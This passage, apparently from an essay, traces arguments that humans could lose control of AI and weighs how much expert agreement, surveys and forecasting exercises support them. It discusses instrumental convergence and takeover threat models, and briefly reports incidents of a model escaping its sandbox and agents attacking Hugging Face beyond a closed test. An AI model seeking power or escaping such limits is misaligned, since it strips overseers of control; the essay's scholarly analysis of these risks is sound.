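These reasons concern how capable AI systems will become and when, but they don't show that such systems would escape control. To support that claim, Hinton argued that an agent able to set its own subgoals would quickly find that gaining more control helps with almost everything. This is instrumental convergence, and he may have learned it from others. He had discussed the danger with Bostrom in 2015, Raffi Khatchadourian reported in a *New Yorker* profile. Hinton was already pessimistic then about how governments would use AI, and didn't expect human-level machines before 2070. When Bostrom asked why he kept doing the research, he said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". His change of mind in 2023 was therefore mostly about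 timing.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, had a similar reason. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to expect human-level AI within about 5 to 20 years, when he had previously thought it would probably take much longer. He already knew the arguments about control, and in 2019 he had recommended Russell's book *Human Compatible* as essential reading. He has said he didn't take the danger to heart sooner partly because researchers want to feel good about their work.

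Hinton and Bengio are therefore strong witnesses on the progress of neural networks, which they knew from their own research. But on whether a capable agent would seek control, they mostly endorse an argument that others had already made. Their endorsement is still informative, since they could have rejected the argument, as LeCun does.

### A route from ethics and product practice

The most independent of these arguments may come from people who don't rely on the theory of agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They reviewed agent products, industry surveys, news articles and earlier research, and sorted AI agents into five levels by how much the system is allowed to decide.

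1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a person has written.
3. It chooses which tools to use and what to enter into them.
4. It decides which steps to take and when to stop, using functions that people have provided.
5. It writes new code and runs it.

They then considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. Autonomy can increase some benefits, such as efficiency, but it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. For example, an agent that can use someone's bank account to buy things can also empty it. At the highest level of autonomy, an agent can create security breaches that its developers didn't foresee, because they no longer control which code it runs.

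Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They support agents that leave people some control. As a warning, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People found the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

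None of this assumes that an agent wants anything. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have the mental states that philosophers usually require for genuine agency. They mention instrumental convergence only in passing, as a comparison for how harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. So they knew of the older tradition, but a reader could reject every argument about utility functions and still accept their case.

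Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is less convincing. Their sample code for the top level takes a user's request, writes a program and runs it. Coding assistants do that every day, and people find them useful. The definition avoids this problem by referring to constraints, but that makes an agent's level depend on whether its constraints hold. About a year and a half after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be working inside a closed test.

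### Influences

The table gives each writer's main premise and conclusion, and any recorded influences. A recorded influence doesn't show that the writer took the whole argument from that source, and writers with no recorded influences may still have been influenced by others.

| Who and when | Starting field | Main premise | Conclusion | Known influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Mathematics | Machines could learn from each other and wouldn't die | We should expect them to take control at some stage | Butler |
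| Wiener, 1960 | Mathematics | Fast machines follow instructions literally | We must be sure of a machine's purpose before starting it | Butler; conversation with Turing |
| Good, 1965 | Statistics | A smart enough machine can design a smarter one | People need such a machine, provided it is docile | Turing, neural network research, science fiction |
| Minsky, date unclear | AI | More computing power helps with a hard problem | A machine might take over Earth's resources | Record silent on this remark; knew Vinge's work |
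| Vinge, 1993 | Mathematics, fiction | Superhuman minds would outwit their keepers | The human era would end | Von Neumann, Good |
| Yudkowsky, about 2003 | Self-taught | Intelligence doesn't bring morality | Someone must solve alignment | Good, Vinge, the extropians list |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Physics, computer science | Rational agents share certain drives | People must design utility functions carefully | Economics; Yudkowsky |
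| Legg, 2008 | Reinforcement learning theory | Intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals | People should prepare for near-absolute power | Hutter, Kurzweil |
| Hutter, 2012 | Reinforcement learning theory | Intelligent agents compete for computing power | Individual lives may lose value | The philosopher David Chalmers; record unclear on the rest |
| Bostrom, 2012 | Philosophy | Intelligence fits almost any goal, and most goals favour similar means | Superintelligent agents could be dangerous | Omohundro, Yudkowsky, the extropians list |
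| Russell, 2010s | AI | Machines optimise the objective they receive | A more capable machine with the wrong values could be disastrous | Wiener, Omohundro, Bostrom |
| Hinton, 2023 | Neural networks | Digital systems may learn better than brains | They may soon surpass people and take control | Conversation with Bostrom; record unclear on the rest |
| Bengio, 2023 | Neural networks | Progress is much faster than expected | Losing control has become an urgent risk | Russell, Hinton |
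| Mitchell and colleagues, 2025 | AI ethics | More autonomy leaves people less control | Nobody should build fully autonomous agents | Product research, Asimov; brief mention of instrumental convergence |

The conclusions of Wiener and of Mitchell and colleagues depend least on the arguments about power-seeking. They are also among the least dramatic, since neither requires a machine that outsmarts everyone. From Good onwards, most writers who expected superintelligence belong to one chain of influence, although several of them added new ideas.

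### What the worried disagree about

People who agree that humans could lose control of AI disagree widely about how likely this is. In 2023, MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In a radio interview in December 2024, Hinton put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Russell and Legg made conditional claims in the works described here, so deriving a probability from them requires your own estimate of how likely the conditions are to hold.

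Some people who expect humans to lose control of AI don't consider it a disaster. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told a conference that superintelligent machines wouldn't be under our control and that ordinary humans would inevitably become less important. He wanted laws and other institutions to make this go well. The roboticist Hans Moravec went further and welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. It would be misleading to count either of them as a supporter of MIRI's position.

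The dates vary just as much. Turing allowed a thousand years. In 1965, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, and none did. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Estimates varied even within MIRI, where a 2023 poll of most of its researchers had a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. The mean was higher partly because one person said 52. A wrong date is evidence against the forecaster's judgement of progress, but not against the argument about what such a machine would do.

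The proposed remedies sometimes contradict each other. Good suggested in 1982 that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of designing an ethical one. Soares and Fallenstein thought it unsafe to leave such problems to a machine. Moravec argued in 1988 that people had little choice about building intelligent machines, because a growing and capable civilisation is more likely to survive other dangers, such as asteroids and deadly viruses.

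Thomas Dietterich, another AI researcher, thought in 2015 that the dangerous step in an intelligence explosion was giving new systems their own resources and freedom to act. He proposed limiting those resources, which he considered easy in practice because engineers do it whenever they test something new. Vinge and Good would have expected a clever system to get around such limits. The July incident shows that limiting an agent's resources during a test can be harder than Dietterich assumed, though it doesn't settle the matter for superintelligent machines.

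MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, if they won't yet, to build the legal and technical means to halt it later. Yudkowsky and Soares would then enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with its shift towards public communication. She thought research to support safety standards would do more to persuade regulators and AI companies. Bengio has proposed building AI systems that explain and predict without acting as agents, while Russell wants agents that remain uncertain about what people want. Mitchell and colleagues would restrict what agents may do on their own, whatever their goals.

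## How much does agreement among thinkers prove?

People often cite the agreement of eminent thinkers such as Turing, Wiener, Good, Russell, Hinton and Bengio as evidence that the danger is real. How much their agreement proves depends on why they agree. There are four main explanations, and more than one could be true.

- The danger is real and visible from several sides. If so, thinkers who have had no contact with each other should reach the worry from different premises, and tests should turn up the behaviour they expected.
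- The thinkers share sources. Most of them should then have read or met one another, and the worry should be rarer among people outside their circle.
- They share one idealised model of an agent. The worry should then be common among people who think of AI systems as maximising something, and people who reject that model should mostly be sceptics.
- Mostly worried people enter the field and get heard. A broad sample of AI researchers should then be much less worried than the people who write books and give interviews about the danger.

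### Counting voices

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh opinions. You multiply your starting odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a thinker who looks into loss of control has a 60% chance of voicing the worry if it is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. Hearing one thinker voice it doubles the odds that it is sound, because 0.6/0.3 = 2. Hearing ten independent thinkers voice it multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who gave the worry a 1% chance of being sound should now give it about 91%.

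If nine of the ten repeat what the tenth told them, the odds double only once, and the same person should go from 1% to about 2%.

Informed dissenters also change the odds that the worry is sound. If a thinker has a 60% chance of voicing a sound worry, they have a 40% chance of rejecting it, compared with a 70% chance of rejecting an unsound one. Each dissenter therefore multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Ten independent dissenters reduce the combined multiplier from 1,024 to about 4, which takes someone from 1% to just under 4%. This makes sense because we would expect twelve of the twenty thinkers to be worried if the worry is sound and six if it isn't, and the actual number, ten, is a little closer to twelve.

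Nobody knows the real probabilities. If they were 50% and 40%, agreement among ten people who judged independently would multiply the odds by only 9. But the example shows that whether people judged independently and how many disagree matter more than how many names are on the list.

LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor know the arguments and reject them. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes two more dissenters. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the predictions. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks a machine that tried to make a deadly virus would probably fail, because every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. But Xing's objection is about how an AI system would kill everyone, so it doesn't count against the claim that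 people could lose control of one. Dissenters can also copy each other, and when they do, their numbers should be discounted in the same way.

### Ideas that several people had

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientists often make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases. Most had two discoverers, and a couple had nine. Merton thought this happened because the necessary knowledge and tools had become available to everyone in a field, so if one person had missed the discovery, another would have made it.

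Merton's work gives less support than it first seems to for the view that several people saw a real danger. His cases were mostly discoveries that turned out to be correct, so they don't show how often several people independently make the same mistake. His explanation would also apply to mistakes, since shared knowledge can include shared errors.

Two nineteenth-century astronomers independently reached the same correct conclusion, but they also shared a mistake. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each calculated where an unknown planet must be to cause this. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to the place Le Verrier had given. But both men had put its orbit at least 20% too far from the Sun, because they had started from the same faulty rule about the spacing of planets. Le Verrier later used similar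 reasoning to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet called Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist.

Repeated observation confirmed Neptune but not Vulcan. For loss of control, the nearest equivalent is watching what AI systems do. The reward-seeking model that broke out of its sandbox and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are better evidence than another famous thinker's agreement, because their behaviour didn't depend on what any person had read, though it may have depended on what the models had read. These incidents support the claim that capable agents can pursue unintended goals and get past barriers, but not yet the claim that such agents would try to take over the world.

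Wiener's argument and that of Mitchell and colleagues rely least on the other arguments, and both support the modest claim that people can lose control of a machine by giving it too much speed or freedom. Because the two arguments are so different, their agreement is some evidence for that claim. Neither implies that superintelligent machines would probably wipe us out.

### What a follower adds

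Shared sources explain much of the remaining agreement, since most of the writers who expected superintelligence belong to one chain of influence. But it would be hasty to count all their views as a single opinion.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey replied that people can depend on a source without following it blindly. They may check the argument, compare it with what they know, and reject it if it looks wrong.

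Suppose one thinker publishes the argument, and nine others read it and endorse the worry. Each reader had an 80% chance of endorsing it if the worry is sound and a 60% chance if it isn't, because the argument is persuasive and the flaw is hard to spot. The first thinker's view doubles the odds that the worry is sound, and each reader's endorsement multiplies them by 0.8/0.6, so together the ten multiply the odds by about 27. Ten thinkers who reached the worry independently would multiply them by 1,024, and the first thinker alone would multiply them by 2.

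Hinton and Bengio are closer to Lackey's readers than to Goldman's followers, since LeCun, with a similar background, turned down much the same arguments.

This calculation assumes that the nine readers make their mistakes independently. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who study group decisions, showed why that assumption is often wrong even when people never talk to each other. The Marquis de Condorcet proved that the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each member judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. But people usually form their opinions from the same evidence. If ten thousand forecasters all rely on one satellite picture, they will all be wrong whenever the picture is misleading. If that happens one day in ten, adding more forecasters cannot make the majority right more than 90% of the time.

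An extreme case comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered a question from an earlier survey of researchers. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included discussions of that survey, so their answers are interesting as a summary of what people have written rather than as 241 new opinions.

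### One model of an agent

Thinkers can also agree because they simplify the world in the same way. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result *robust* if people can reach it by several independent methods. The physicist Jean Perrin, for instance, calculated the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas from the colour of the sky, the jiggling of tiny particles in water, radioactive decay and several other phenomena. The answers were close, and such different methods are unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount.

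Wimsatt also warned that methods can look independent when they aren't. Biologists had built several mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups over others, and the models all implied that it was usually too weak to matter. When Michael Wade reviewed them in 1978, he found that they shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak. In his own experiments with flour beetles, group selection had large effects.

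Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, a biologist and a philosopher, developed this point further in 1993. If we know at least one of several models is true, anything they all imply must also be true. But usually we know that every model is a simplification, so a conclusion they share may come from something the models have in common rather than from a fact about the world.

Even a small chance of a shared flaw greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. If the worry is sound, the chance that ten independent thinkers all voice it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If it isn't, the chance is about 0.0006%. Now suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the thinkers' shared model has a flaw that would lead all ten to the worry whether or not it is sound. That adds about 0.1 percentage points to both figures, so the ratio between them falls from 1,024 to about 7. If the chance of a flaw is one in a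 hundred, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and the ten thinkers' agreement is weaker evidence than the view of a single thinker whose model we could trust completely.

Many of the arguments share a model. Omohundro, Russell, Tarsney and, in his first theorems, Turner all start from an agent that maximises something. If real AI systems turn out to be nothing like such an agent, all these arguments get weaker together.

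One remedy is to change the assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. Turner and Tadepalli did this by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal, which makes their result more robust than the first theorems. However, the new proof also counts settings by swapping them around, so anyone who thinks we can learn little about trained systems from such counts can object to both for the same reason.

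Whether someone accepts the shared model doesn't fully predict whether they are worried. Perrier and Bennett reject it for language models and are sceptical of the worry, as we would expect. Thornley denies that a capable agent must maximise expected utility, but he worries enough about shutdown to work on it. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that today's systems are agents in any deep sense, but they don't want anyone to build the most autonomous ones. LeCun wants to build machines that plan by optimising objectives, and he thinks people will be able to keep them safe.

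### Who gets heard

The calculation with ten voices also assumed that nobody picked those ten for their views, but people who list worried thinkers do exactly that. Suppose a hundred people have looked into the question. We would expect about 60 of them to be worried if the worry is sound and about 30 if it isn't. Because it is easy to find ten worried people in either case, a list of ten is almost no evidence. We would need to know what share of the hundred agreed.

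Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and many came from safety teams. We can still learn from the interviews why informed people are worried, but not how common the worry is.

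Audiences are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a discussion at Harvard. Beforehand, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was around 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard question was slightly different and was asked more than two years later, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

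Selection can also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Someone who expects a technology to end in disaster may well choose another career. So we can't treat the average researcher as a neutral judge, though large surveys are still much better than lists.

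### What AI researchers say

Two surveys from 2024 seem to contradict each other. In one, hardly anyone named existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster) as their main worry. In the other, half the researchers put the chance of such a disaster at 10% or more.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey by University College London. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey offered lists of risks and benefits to choose from and also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories.

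| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of human oversight in decisions | 1.9% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

The table shows only some of the categories, and their ranking depends partly on how the team drew the lines between them. The last four all relate to losing control, and together they come to about 10%, nearly as much as malicious use. That total may count some answers twice, since an answer could fall into up to three categories. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so if these were grouped too, worries about what people do with AI would still be far ahead.

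In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the results a clear corrective to media hype. But she adds that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. She also acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgement. One answer under "alignment and control" is about making important decisions with AI without knowing whether it serves our interests, which could describe a rogue superintelligence or a bad program for approving loans.

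The other survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers about the future since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When the answers to three versions of the question are combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

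The median had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answers. Katja Grace, Korzekwa and their colleagues at AI Impacts found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the question.

The two surveys differ mostly in their questions. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. Another might put the chance of extinction at only 1% but worry about it most because so much is at stake. So we can't work out either figure from the other. It would also be wrong to read 3% as the share of researchers who take the danger seriously, or 10% as the share who expect it.

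The London team's open question also let people name any danger they liked, while AI Impacts asked specifically for the probability of extinction. Giving an outcome a probability of zero feels rash once a question has described it. The AI Impacts survey shows how much the framing of a question can change the answers. The researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098.

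Something similar happened in 2023, when researchers were asked about extinction. One version of the question asked about future AI advances in general, and another asked only about people's inability to control future AI systems. The narrower version should get the lower probability, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The median was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the general one. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the more specific story seems to have made extinction feel more likely.

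AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by noting that four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023. That gives some protection against one version's wording skewing the results. But Orzack and Sober's objection also applies, because all four versions describe a terrible outcome and ask how probable it is. If asking this way raises the answers, it raises them for every version.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Dietterich read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to answer, partly because some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it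 is important to know whether most researchers see such a danger, and that at least one survey should ask.

Van Erven's complaint matters a lot here. A researcher could answer 10% because they fear that a dictator will use AI to build a virus, or because they expect people to hand over their decisions bit by bit. The general question therefore measures how bad researchers think AI could get, not how many of them accept that a capable agent would resist correction.

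The researchers who answered may not be typical either. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, as did 7.6% of those invited to the London survey. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues, while the London team included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. AI Impacts thinks people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in its sample, because these companies publish less at such venues than they used to.

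A poll from October 2026 suggests that the two results can come from the same people. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that can improve themselves. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But most respondents thought the major risks would come from how people use AI and how its spread affects society, and nearly half expected its long-term effects to be good. The sample is small, but the poll is more recent than the Hugging Face attack.

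Survey results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if things carried on as usual. A loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, was enough to qualify, so this result is less alarming than it first seems next to AI Impacts' result.

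The surveys therefore suggest that worried people are more likely to be heard, since the typical researcher is much less alarmed than the people in Palisade's videos. But they don't support the stronger claim that only a few insiders see any danger. The median estimate of 10% is very high for such a serious danger, even though asking the question differently might halve it.

### When the two sides talk

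If the danger is real and visible to anyone who looks carefully, sceptics should become more worried as they study the arguments, whereas worried people should calm down when they meet good objections if the arguments are weak. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tested this with an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree.

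FRI recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts on AI or its risks, and 11 sceptics. Two of the sceptics were experts, but most were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. For eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them online and looked for questions that might settle the dispute. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

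| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The participants' estimates hardly changed. The worried group lowered theirs a little, but many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

At the end, the two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 200. Eight independent people like those in the first example, each doubling the odds, would be enough to close that gap, since 2⁸ = 256. The sceptics had spent eight weeks with eleven worried people and knew of many more, but they evidently didn't regard them as independent witnesses with that much insight. The worried group didn't treat the disagreement of so many successful forecasters as a strong reason to give up their view either. Both groups cared much more about the arguments than about how many people made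 them.

This result counts against the view that the case is obvious once you understand it. It also makes it less likely that the worry spreads simply because people hear about it, since the sceptics heard about it for two months and didn't come to share it. But FRI chose people because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm opinions may be the hardest to persuade. That selection also means we can't use the even split between the groups to estimate how many informed people are on each side.

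The groups didn't disagree much about whether AI would become very capable this century. One remaining dispute was about the longer run. FRI asked whether AI would cause severe harm (extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being) at any time in the next thousand years. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so most of the sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well. They expected the serious trouble to come later or to fall short of a permanent catastrophe. For an outcome somewhat less extreme than existential catastrophe, the sceptics' estimate rose to 1% and the worried group's to 32%, so the gap was still wide.

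The other dispute was about starting assumptions. The sceptics gave a lot of weight to how slowly the world usually changes and to the poor record of doom predictions, so they wanted strong evidence before accepting one. The worried group thought that building something more capable than ourselves is dangerous by default, and that the burden of proof is on those who say it will be fine. Learning more details about AI can't settle which starting assumption is right.

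FRI also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the groups closer together. The best one was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the groups' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point on average. The Hugging Face attack was partial evidence for such a finding, because the agents gained access nobody had given them and passed their work on to fresh copies. If the forecasts were right, the attack should have changed most of these people's views only slightly.

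## Should the arguments be discounted because of who makes them?

The people in FRI's project had eight weeks to study the arguments. Most people spend a few minutes on them, and in that time it is easier to judge the people making the arguments than the arguments themselves. Critics mainly complain that these advocates belong to a strange community, that they have money or status at stake, that their earlier forecasts were bad, and that no evidence could ever prove them wrong. The last complaint, if true, would weaken the arguments no matter who made them. The other three matter only to the extent that you are taking the advocates' word for something.

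### Taking someone's word

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares two speakers: Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. If each makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, it is sensible to believe Barry and doubt Charles. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, Barry's fame adds very little reason to believe him over Charles.

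Yudkowsky compares this to a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. In the same way, a true claim tends to have good arguments behind it, and the arguments persuade the experts. Once you have the whole argument,

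P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

This rule is convenient for Yudkowsky, who has few formal credentials. But readers can check the probabilities themselves, so they can accept the rule without relying on his authority.

He also sets out its limits. Experts are more likely to know about counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging some steps takes decades of experience. He therefore thinks people should trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability slightly more than they trust him, even when both make the same statement. An early commenter objected that full technical cases are rare, and that what people publish is often a small part of what convinced them. Another, writing 17 years later, pointed out that popular cranks are good at debating and that audiences overestimate their own understanding.

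Readers can easily check some of the case about losing control themselves, whoever makes it. For example, they can go through the 24 arrangements of rewards in the four-outcome model. But nobody can calculate how often training will produce an agent that badly wants power, so on that question readers have to rely partly on other people's judgement.

Suppose a conclusion depends on some mathematics, which you have checked and are 99% sure of, and on a forecast about training, which you can't check. You would give the forecast a 60% chance of being right if you trusted the forecaster and 20% if you didn't. Losing trust in the forecaster cuts your confidence in the conclusion from about 59% to about 20%, but you should still be 99% sure of the mathematics.

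Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice can do when two experts disagree about something the novice can't judge. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their past record. (His guru with blind followers comes from the same paper. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind that example isn't true in general.)

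If one expert in a debate has an answer to every point and the other never does, a novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on speed and polish, though, since a lawyer can coach a witness to have both. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* adds that trying to settle the question yourself is extremely unpromising when the experts have training you lack. That seems right for the parts of the case that need long experience of training AI models, but it doesn't apply to a list of 24 arrangements.

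### Interests

To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have picked more promising drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. Still, if two reports disagree and you know nothing else about them, who sponsored them is a good reason to prefer one over the other.

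Nearly everyone in AI has something at stake. AI companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, and lose if governments stop them from building more. Safety organisations raise money from people who are worried, while some of the best-known sceptics work for companies that regulation would slow down. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a novice should think when all the experts may be biased. One reasonable answer is that discounting both sides by a similar amount should make you less sure of each without favouring either.

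Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. For example, MIRI admitted in 2024 that the founders of its Agent Foundations team had lost hope of significant results in time. Gillen also gave his own team's research a low ranking. People who wanted only to raise money for research would be unlikely to volunteer such things. But MIRI had by then turned to warning the public, so it still had a reason to keep people worried.

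### Strange company

In 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". MIRI published a reply that paraphrases 22 of his objections. Half are about the arguments themselves, and half are about how believing them affects people. He says believers come to think that enormous value and power depend on them, pick up other bizarre beliefs, develop a hero complex and join something like a religion.

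People have predicted many times that the world would suddenly be transformed, and most of them were wrong and harmed themselves by acting on their predictions. For example, someone who believes a UFO will soon take them away is likely to make poor financial decisions.

MIRI replied that past human error is weak evidence about machines. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. A useful objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. Mockery doesn't meet that standard, because a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says that it is 5.

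MIRI's test is good, but Cegłowski's historical point partly passes it. Someone who bet against everyone who claimed to be able to fly would have won nearly every bet. If one in a hundred movements that predict a transformed world is right, then a new one should start with a probability of about 1%, and its arguments have to raise it from there. Evidence that is ten times more likely if the movement is right than if it is wrong would raise the probability to about 9%. MIRI accepts that looking crankish should count against an idea at first, but gives this much less weight once someone has heard the arguments.

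Cegłowski also objected to the arguments themselves, and readers can judge his objections and MIRI's reply without knowing anything about either side's temperament. He said the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft, and suggested that a superintelligent machine might lack ambition too. MIRI agreed that people aren't maximisers and that designers might be able to build machines with limited goals. But it expected companies to pay for systems that solve many problems quickly, because a machine that only plays games would be much less profitable.

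Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a more political charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). They argue that the drive to build AI with general abilities grew out of several overlapping ideologies, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). They trace these ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics. They criticise people who promise utopia as well as people who warn of extinction, because they think both kinds of talk help a small group gain power and distract from the harm AI already does to marginalised people.

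The history of an idea may explain people's interest in it, but it doesn't settle whether the idea is true. MIRI argued in answer to Cegłowski that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear safety by how much they admire the temperament of Leó Szilárd, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The same reasoning applies here. MIRI also expects concern about one danger of AI to draw attention to others, though it offers no data. At least among the researchers who answered the London survey, misuse remained a far more common worry than extinction.

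Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about who should hold power. If the members of a movement want to run AI companies or write the rules for them, everyone else has to trust their judgement, so their ideology is relevant. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history, and many of the people they criticise would agree with it. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job against that job, but they have no such standard for a system that is supposed to do everything.

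### Yudkowsky's forecasts

Yudkowsky has said that AI is almost certain to kill everyone, and some people believe it largely because he does. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that they shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Several of Garfinkel's examples are about Yudkowsky's old forecasts.

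- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. He expected it to cause human extinction unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI system that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and building a machine that could rewrite itself. He gave computing power and data much less importance than they have turned out to have.

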